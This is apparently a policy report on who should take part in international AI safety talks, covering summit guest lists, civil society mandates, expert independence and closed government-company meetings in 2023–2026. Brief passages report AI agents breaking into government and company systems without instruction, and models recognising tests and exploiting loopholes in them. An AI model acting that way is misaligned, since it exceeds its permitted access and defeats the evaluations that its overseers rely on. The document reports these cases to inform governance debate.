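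Hong and Page measured how well each solver did alone, then formed groups of the ten best and groups of ten picked at random. Within a group, each solver started where the previous one had got stuck, and they continued until none could find a higher value. The random groups averaged about 94.5 and the groups of the best about 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

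Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which holds under these conditions:

- The problem is too hard for any one solver always to find the best answer.
- Every solver has some skill, so each gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
- For any answer except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
- The pool is large, and the group drawn from it is fairly large too.

All the solvers must also agree on which of two answers is better.

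In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's conditions come close to assuming its conclusion. In a very large pool, the best solver will have many exact copies, so the "group of the best" is one solver repeated, and every copy gets stuck at the same point. The third condition guarantees that for any wrong answer, some solver can improve it. A large random group will include such a solver, so it wins. Thompson attributed the random group's advantage in the simulation to randomness rather than diversity, since programmers have long known that adding some randomness can improve a search.

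Her criticism makes the result a poor guide to whom to invite, though it doesn't change the simulation's numbers. The condition that everyone ranks the answers in the same way is an even bigger problem at a summit. The guests at Bletchley disagreed about which harms mattered most, so they had no common scale on which a mixed group could find a better answer. Hong and Page were also studying different methods of searching, and a guest's background is only a rough guide to her methods. Ten rights groups with the same legal training could get stuck on the same answer, just as ten engineers could. The examples of data labellers and welfare claimants support the knowledge argument better than the theorem does.

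### Contradicting a claim in public

An outsider can also say openly that a company is wrong. A government may hesitate to do this if it depends on the company for access to its models. A rival developer has the knowledge to challenge the company, but similar questions about its own products might embarrass it. Birtwistle told the Science Media Centre that people should check the claims of industry and governments against "the best available evidence" and not just accept the hype.

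An episode from the autumn of 2026 shows how an outsider can challenge a misleading claim, although this claim came from a minister rather than a company. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told the Labour Party conference that the country had in effect already banned *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. One of his reasons was that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban.

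Buyers could correct Narayan without a seat at any summit because Narayan had spoken in public. A seat makes a difference only when people make claims in private and the guest can repeat them afterwards. The Bletchley summaries are unattributed, so readers can't tell whether anyone challenged a company there. A guest also needs evidence, and the communique's signatories asked for independent evaluators to have access to data and models on terms that regulators and researchers set. Without such access, a campaigner in a closed session may suspect that a company's account of its safety tests is wrong but be unable to show it.

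### Whom advocacy groups represent

Charities aren't elected, so opponents of civil society seats can ask why a charity's director should have a say that an ordinary citizen doesn't. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group claimed that the signatories of the open letter "represent the interests of millions of people". This is fairly easy to defend for the unions, because the TUC alone has 48 member unions, whose 5.5 million members can vote in union elections or leave. But a research institute has no such members. It may study people's interests carefully, but nobody can remove it for getting them wrong. Even the TUC has a weaker mandate on biological weapons than on dismissal by algorithm, because few people are thinking about biological weapons when they join a union.

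The usual reply is that nobody elected the companies' executives either. This shows that hosts don't treat election as a condition for a seat, but it doesn't give a charity a mandate. Executives are there because they control the models, and a charity needs another reason for a seat, such as its knowledge or its members.

A better reply distinguishes between advising and deciding. An adviser needs something useful to say, and ministers can ignore her, but someone who helps decide needs authority from the people the decision binds. The communique's signatories mostly gave advice, and admitted how few they were. The open letter called for a "powerful say and equal seat", which comes closer to deciding, so the objection has more force against it. The objection also has more force against one half of Davies and Birtwistle's proposal, a formal role in setting policy, because that requires a stronger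 mandate than a role in scrutinising it.

### Whether more causes crowd out severe risks

The open letter covers firing by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses squeezed out by large firms. A two-day meeting can't cover all of these and also discuss loss of control in any detail. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, told the Science Media Centre that Britain had "wisely limited" attendance to keep the conversation productive. Wheeler also thought that two days couldn't cover every safety issue, and that the hosts were right to choose newer problems that had received too little attention.

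Davies and Birtwistle answered that governments didn't have to choose between risks, because testing before release and clear accountability for companies help against many of them. They are right about these measures, since outsiders could find both discrimination and help with weapons if the law obliged developers to let them test their models. But a summit's time is limited, and discussing loan decisions leaves less of it for cyber attacks. The tests also differ, and a laboratory that checks for knowledge of pathogens won't find bias in a hiring tool unless somebody asks it to look.

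Later summits widened their agendas, and some participants thought severe risks got less attention as a result. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a Deccan Herald article that supports public participation, conceded that the "exclusive" Bletchley summit had come closest to concrete government commitments. But campaigners on loan decisions or surveillance did not cause the later shift in focus. CSIS reported that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed by the Paris declaration. It blamed leaders who preferred to talk about speeding up AI, at a summit where industry and investors came to show their products and find business.

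The New Delhi summit is harder to judge. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) favoured smaller gatherings without national prestige at stake, because New Delhi was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". But it said these gatherings should include civil society alongside policymakers, developers and scientists. Balanced Economy Project's *India’s AI Summit* also found the event crowded, but considered the refusal of the United States and China to accept binding obligations a bigger obstacle. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) disputes that safety was dropped from the agenda, asking whose safety people mean. On this evidence, a crowded programme is a real problem, but a host can avoid it by limiting a session's topics without excluding civil society.

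### Groups that put severe risks first

Some civil society groups put severe risks first, though much of the dispute treats civil society as a single bloc that wants to talk about present harms. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before Bletchley another group of signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international AI safety treaty, according to ContentEngine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. The signatories of the TUC's letter took nearly the opposite position and dismissed the focus on existential risk as speculation.

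In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The signatories listed in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* include the heads of PauseAI US, ControlAI and SaferAI, which campaign or do research on severe risks.

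There is also a dispute about whether civil society groups should attend at all. AI Now Institute's January 2026 essay *Reframing Impact* asks whether groups that challenge technology companies should still engage with the summits. The institute worried that formal support for voluntary promises creates an "illusion of progress".

Representatives of PauseAI US and the TUC would raise different dangers and ask for different remedies, so a host that offers civil society only one seat has to choose a side. This makes the guest list harder to draw up, but it isn't a reason to leave the sector out. Developers also disagree among themselves, and Britain still invited ten of them to the second day of its summit.

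The two camps have also moved closer. At its panel in New Delhi, the Ada Lovelace Institute took up the red lines that groups concerned with severe risks had been promoting. By the autumn of 2026, the open letter's contrast between remote frontier risks and harm in the "here and now" had become less clear. Breese cites reports that agents from American frontier laboratories had carried out cyber attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. People who depend on those public services have the same kind of concrete stake in frontier safety that the unions had claimed for workers.

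### The criticism in late 2026

In 2026 critics increasingly turned from the summits' guest lists to decisions that companies and governments make elsewhere. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, described world leaders sitting with technology executives at the G7 meeting in June while everyone else looked on. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, and had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. She preferred the United Nations' new scientific panel, whose 40 researchers come from many regions. Her remedy was shared and open science, which would bring in more researchers but not necessarily more campaigners. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, likewise saw a wider trend of corporate leaders "sitting at the table" in international talks.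 In September Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argued that a few private firms were writing rules for public life without involving citizens.

The most direct criticism came on 12 October, when Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials were making decisions about a dangerous technology in private meetings. Austin criticised both the voluntary accord that AI companies had just signed at the White House and a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint safety body that they would fund themselves. The three companies say they modelled it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Austin points out that a public regulator oversees the brokers' body, while nobody would oversee the AI companies' body.

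Austin also cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The polls support the claim that many people want stricter rules than they have, but they don't show that people want charities to negotiate for them. A government could act on the polls without inviting anyone to the talks. Austin's complaint that no legislature or public vote had authorised the arrangements is mainly an argument for involving elected lawmakers, as was the communique's 2023 call for laws.

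Britain will soon have to decide again whom to invite to AI talks. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI "centre stage" during the country's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a global code, Breese reports. Parliament has already questioned developers in public. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses for a committee session on 13 October: four specialists in AI and its safety, three officials, and four policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list included no trade union, consumer body or rights group, though this was only one session of a longer inquiry.

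## The case for independent experts, and the test of their independence

The main argument for inviting independent experts is that they can check a developer's account of its own model. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to play down its dangers.

In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters of King's College London argued that it suits the leading developers to exaggerate both the abilities and the dangers of their products, because governments will then keep turning to them for advice. An expert therefore has to be able to tell a minister when a risk is smaller than the company claims, as well as when it is larger.

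In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel warned that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI systems (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The panel also described the institutions that should provide independent assessments as "embryonic" (The Indian Express, *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*).

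### What it takes to check a claim

Checking a developer's claim about a model requires technical skill, access to the model and the freedom to publish the result.

The skill of testing models is getting harder to acquire. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the test. A tester who doesn't notice this may record good behaviour that stops once the model is on sale.

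Access depends partly on how many attempts a tester is allowed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving dangerous help on each attempt. A tester with ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a tester with 100 attempts has a chance of less than 1%. A company that allows only a few attempts can therefore get a clean result without lying.

Freedom to publish matters because withholding some results misleads people. If ten groups test a model and the company can block the three that found a problem, the public sees seven clean reports. An expert without any access can still point out flaws in a company's published test methods, but she can't tell whether the company left out its worst results.

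### Three ways of organising scientific advice

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with full discretion over the content, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

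Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people to a panel that gives Bengio "technical feedback only". The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Outside organisations also comment on drafts. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers use comments "where appropriate", so a company can object to a passage but can't veto it. About 30 organisations reviewed the draft as civil society. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so this report classifies them that way too, though the list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

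The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a body of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without prescribing policy. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

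Paraguay and the United States cast the two votes against, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the next is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

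Scientists have also met without a government mandate. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

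The dialogues answer to no government, so the scientists can recommend policy. In their Venice statement, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they called on developers to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines, such as replicating autonomously or deceiving their creators. But the dialogues are meant to reduce extreme risks, so scientists who doubt those risks have less reason to attend. Agreement among the participants is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the UN's 40 would be.

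The three groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and signs the dialogues' statements. Yao, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report, and Ludermir and Schölkopf also sit on the UN panel. The same warning from all three groups therefore amounts to fewer than three separate opinions.

### An academic at Bletchley

Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and director of the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, Margetts (2023) described herself as "one of the very few academics attending the actual Summit", but the guest list included about twenty universities and academic institutes.

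She writes that each roundtable had 35 delegates. Eight such tables would need 280 people, nearly twice the number at the summit, so the sessions presumably ran in two rounds and each guest could join about two. The delegates agreed that countries had to cooperate, and they talked a lot about common standards for measuring and testing models. They disagreed about who should lead, and argued for at least eight different international organisations.

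Margetts also valued the conversations outside the sessions, where senior people from governments, companies and civil society could advance projects that had barely begun. She had doubts about the summit's narrow scope and disliked hearing repeatedly from the plenary stage that "science fiction has become science fact". But she left thinking the summit had made definite progress, especially on testing.

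She doesn't describe anyone checking a company's claim about its model, which isn't surprising, since nobody can evaluate a model during a roundtable. An expert has to do that work beforehand and can then use the seat to confront the company with the result in front of ministers.

### Four counts of independence

An expert can be independent of developers but not of governments, or the reverse. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of independence and finds that the UN panel has shown neither. The host of a talk can test an expert's independence by asking who pays and appoints the expert, who controls access to the models, and where the expert has worked or hopes to work.

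The UN panel names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's report doesn't give the amounts, the conditions or the members' own interests, but they say this is not evidence of capture. They and their publisher also disclose their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received money from the Omidyar Network. If a host refused every expert with such connections, it would have few left to invite.

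Before governments created the UN's AI panel, they argued over who should appoint its experts. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI.

An American official criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel, the Inquirer reported. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but that review was internal. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because of his post at a state-owned bank. Once in office, however, the members don't need UN approval for their findings. Governments have more control over the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, because they approve its summary for policymakers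 line by line.

Bengio's team and the UN panel both summarise existing research, much of it from developers, and neither has a mandate to test models. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems and then bases many of its claims on them. Changing the funder or the appointing body wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer would still control access to the model.

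Oweke counts four panel members, out of 40, whose main job is at a large American technology company. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, but this limit didn't affect the four, because they are from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy and work for different firms.

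Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta were also among the ten companies in the leaders' session at Bletchley. Their three employees may know a great deal about how companies build and test models, and they can't outvote the other 37 people. But if an independent expert is someone who doesn't work for a developer, these three don't qualify.

Future jobs are harder to check, because a researcher who hopes to work for a developer has nothing to declare yet. Researchers also change jobs often. Nicole Wheeler commented on Bletchley as a University of Birmingham researcher, and the 2026 safety report lists her among its writers as an employee of a British state funding agency. Such a move is ordinary and doesn't suggest bias, but it means that information about a guest's employer soon goes out of date.

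### The Alan Turing Institute and the minister

The Alan Turing Institute, one of the three guests that Britain named on the opening morning at Bletchley, depends heavily on government funding. Its main funder, the state body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), awarded it £100 million over five years from 2024, according to Arab48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026).

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reports that Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" and threatened to withdraw its funding if it didn't change. Staff then complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the institute could collapse, according to BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. The chief executive,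 Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September.

Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, but that the institute looked set to continue the defence work. At that point the institute still planned to do more on health and the environment as well, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

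By April 2026 those two subjects had lost priority. UKRI had reviewed the Alan Turing Institute, found its strategy and value for money unsatisfactory, and demanded major changes. An Indonesian summary of The Guardian's reporting, *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), adds that the new chief executive, George Williamson, had worked on national security in government. Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, left to chair the competition regulator. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a further review found the institute on the right track on 30 November.

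The minister was only one cause of the trouble, and a government is entitled to decide what public money should pay for. At the end of 2024, months before Kyle wrote, ninety-three employees had signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership. UnHerd (2025) argued that the institute had brought its problems on itself by having little impact and failing to prepare the government for major advances in AI. It also noted that many of the complaints came from people whose projects the institute had cut.

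The pressure affected which subjects the institute studies. None of these reports contains an allegation that a minister changed a research finding, but the choice of subjects is enough to matter when deciding whom to invite. An institute that concentrates on defence may have more to offer on cyber attacks and less on how AI treats welfare claimants. It is also poorly placed to tell its own government, in front of other governments, that a national AI policy is failing.

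The Turing does better on the other counts, with some reservations. It is a research charity supported by universities including Cambridge and Oxford, and it doesn't sell frontier models. But its leaders can come from companies with an interest in the talks, as Gurr did from Amazon, whose cloud business was in the leaders' session at Bletchley. The institute's researchers also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, as everyone else does.

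### The Ada Lovelace Institute and its foundation

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and remains its main funder. The foundation's wealth comes from the car manufacturer William Morris, later Lord Nuffield, so neither a technology secretary nor a developer can threaten the institute's core budget as Kyle threatened the Turing's. This may help explain why the institute has been able to criticise each summit from Bletchley to Paris, including those it attended, although willingness to criticise doesn't prove independence.

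The institute relies on one large donor. If the foundation's trustees wanted different research, the institute would face the same kind of pressure as the Turing, with less public attention. It also has no right to examine a company's models, and its strengths are in policy and the social effects of technology. It can judge whether a company's promise would hold anyone accountable, but it is less suited to checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A host that wants both kinds of check needs more than one institute. The host also can't learn about a representative's past and future jobs from the institute's funding, so it would have to look at the person the institute sends.

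### Donors who also backed developers

Many AI safety groups rely on philanthropy, and some of their donors have also financed developers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has been a major funder of safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and also finances safety groups.

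The dispute reached the UN in September 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Ties to donors don't show that anyone altered a finding.

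Critics of this funding say it makes safety groups poor judges of the companies. A donor with a stake in a developer gains if governments see frontier AI as immensely powerful and trust only a few firms to build it. The groups' defenders can answer that many of them demand strict testing or even a pause, which would cost the companies money, and that a grant, unlike an investment, earns the donor no return. They can also say that the alternatives are worse, since a group that refused all money from donors, governments and companies would struggle to pay its researchers.

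The first answer is weaker than it looks. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, noted that many people suspect large companies of calling for regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. If they are right, a donor could profit from some of the rules that safety groups propose, though a donor is unlikely to profit from a pause.

The critics' better argument is that funding can skew a panel even when nobody lies or changes their mind for money. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 30 of them think that AI could cause human extinction. A donor who shares their fear funds 20 of those 30 and five of the other 70. If a host then invites only the 25 funded researchers, 80% of the experts in the room will fear extinction, compared with 30% of the field. A government that pays only for defence research, or a company that hires only optimists, produces the same kind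 of distortion. The host can reduce it by finding out who funds each expert and inviting experts with different funders.

### What an expert can't decide

Even an expert who passes all four parts of the test may be wrong. Martin recalls that governments once warned, in good faith, of a "Cyber 9/11", which drew effort away from the ordinary software flaws that thieves were exploiting every day. Ministers therefore need to know how far the experts disagree. Ressa said that the UN panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Tucker and colleagues objected that this obscures disputes that readers should see, since 38 scientists against two is very different from 20 against 20. Britain's procedures for the International AI Safety Report allow the writers to note dissenting views.

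An expert's job also differs from a representative's, because the expert reports what is likely and the representative says what a group wants. Suppose releasing a new medical model a year early would save 200 lives but carry a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so on average the early release saves more people than it kills. Experts can estimate these numbers and argue about whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 5%. At 5%, the expected loss rises to 500 lives. But experts can't settle whether patients should benefit from a risk that could kill other people. A patients' organisation and a laboratory workers' union could accept the same estimates and still disagree about whether to release the model early.

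People often mix up the two roles. Margetts went to Bletchley as an academic but felt she had "many important perspectives to represent", because so few of her colleagues were there. The UN says its panel represents no country, yet it chose the members partly for geographical balance. This balance helps because a researcher at Makerere University in Uganda may know of evidence that a researcher in California has missed. But Ugandans didn't choose the Makerere researcher to speak for them, and she has no authority to accept a risk on their behalf.

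A representative can't do the expert's work either. The TUC's members can instruct it to oppose a release, but their vote can't change the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If the TUC's delegate doubts the developer's estimate of that chance, she needs somebody who has tested the model.

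## The case for talks without outsiders, and the case for talks without developers

Britain's summit at Bletchley was a *mixed meeting* of governments, developers, civil society and independent experts. There are two opposite objections to this format. The first is that urgent or secret matters belong to governments, who may call in the developers concerned but don't need other guests. The second is that companies shouldn't help write the rules that will bind them, so developers should be left out.

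### An emergency with few people in the room

The case for excluding outsiders is strongest in an emergency. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks online by itself, and some agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to touch. Suppose an American company's agent got into the control system of a Chinese power station. Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack. Only the American government could say with authority that it wasn't, and the company would be best placed to switch the agent off. To be believed, American officials might have to explain how they traced the intrusion, which they wouldn't do in front of a rights group or a third country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack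 was under way.

Australia had a milder version of this problem in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the public health system. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the company learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later, through a public mailbox. A reporting deadline and a named official to call might have shortened the delay, but more seats at a summit wouldn't have.

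However, the people in a small emergency meeting may not know what has happened. OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them, Görgen writes. Officials who spoke only to OpenAI would not have heard about them. And if an incident embarrasses both the company and the government, neither has much reason to tell anyone else.

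Defenders of small meetings can reply that Transluce didn't need a seat. It could do its research elsewhere and pass on the results, and a government can hire its own specialists to check a company's claims. This argument is convincing as long as somebody in government is required to read what outsiders send. The secrecy is harder to defend, but a government could publish a full account of the talks once the danger has passed.

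### Three executives and a scientist at the Security Council

Three sets of talks in the autumn of 2026 left out some or all of the outsiders. The first was a session of the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in the chair. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* lists the people who addressed the 15 member states:

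- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models

The day before, a French official said that Bengio would speak first and Amodei and Delangue would join remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

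The session thus included one independent expert but nobody from civil society. An article in IPS Journal complained that, apart from member states' representatives, no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke. It suggested that the Council could have invited Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair. Three of the session's four briefers came from companies, whereas none of the three had a year earlier. The briefers at the September 2025 debate were the UN Secretary-General, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a professor of computer science, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

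In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, an unnamed European diplomat said the aim of the briefing was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI escaping control in ways that affect security, and that such issues "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate". That explains why the Council left unemployment and discrimination to other bodies, but not why it heard three executives and nobody from a laboratory like Transluce. Delangue did have a particular claim to speak, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

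The omission mattered less than it would have in a negotiation, because the speakers were setting out positions in front of the press. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Amodei asked for common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments couldn't leave it to technology companies to protect the public.

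### The White House accord

Six days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at a White House lunch. Görgen writes that about 20 executives and investors came, and names eight of them: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Alex Karp of Palantir. The guests weren't all developers, since Nvidia mainly sells chips that others use to train models. But Görgen mentions no trade union, rights group or academic.

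The accord encourages companies to control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. Independent experts therefore take part only as auditors hired by the companies. Görgen is a hostile source, and a company with such an auditor may still be safer than one with none.

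Trump called the document "a form of protection" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" in the industry. The second remark comes closest to a reason for excluding everyone else, since companies that police themselves would not need outside oversight. But the dispute was about whether they did so adequately, after months in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems. Trump also suggested a committee of ten people to oversee the industry but did not say who would sit on it.

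Neither urgency nor secrecy can justify this guest list. The accord recommends general management practices, and the White House itself published an excerpt.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint safety body that would write rules without government participation. Their representatives have been meeting since July and want to launch it by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Among other things, the body would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI would therefore help decide how quickly companies must report them, although it waited at least ten days before telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

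### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China mostly involved a few senior officials. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The consultations also covered tariffs.

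Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the next round for November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Görgen notes that Trump's executive order defines the term exactly as American law defines artificial intelligence.

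In September, Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In November he added that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). These are good reasons for two governments to talk privately, but not for excluding civil society and independent experts from everything on the agenda. Neither government seems to have offered a reason for that.

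Company executives were closer to the talks. Huang was present at the Trump–Xi summits in May and September, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner after the September meeting. The dinner gave executives access to both leaders, which no campaigner is known to have had, although it was not a negotiation.

By mid-November the incident channel still wasn't working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reported that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet released its account when CNA's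 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was published.

The most specific result came the next day. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In that report, he announced neither a written text nor an opening date for the incident channel.

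Even the basic design of the channel was unsettled. Before Shenzhen, the investor Stephen Wu had asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that China saw infighting in Washington over chip exports and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". If she is right, the channel lacks the main advantage of a small format, which is that each side knows whom to call.

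### Warning a government and writing rules for companies

Much of the dispute over closed talks disappears if we treat incident warnings separately from other talks. When one government warns another about an incident, it needs an official on each side who can be reached at night, a specialist who understands the model, and a contact at the company who can stop it. A fourth or fifth person adds delay and another chance of a leak. Civil society has little claim to take part in these warnings, and an outside expert has one only if she knows something about the incident that the officials don't.

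Setting rules for companies differs from handling an emergency because nobody has to settle the questions within hours, and most of the answers can be public. The rules cover what a developer must test, whom it must tell about an accident and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so. A government that meets the companies alone hears mainly from the people who will bear the cost of complying. The White House accord was about rules for companies, but its organisers chose whom to invite as though they were dealing with an emergency.

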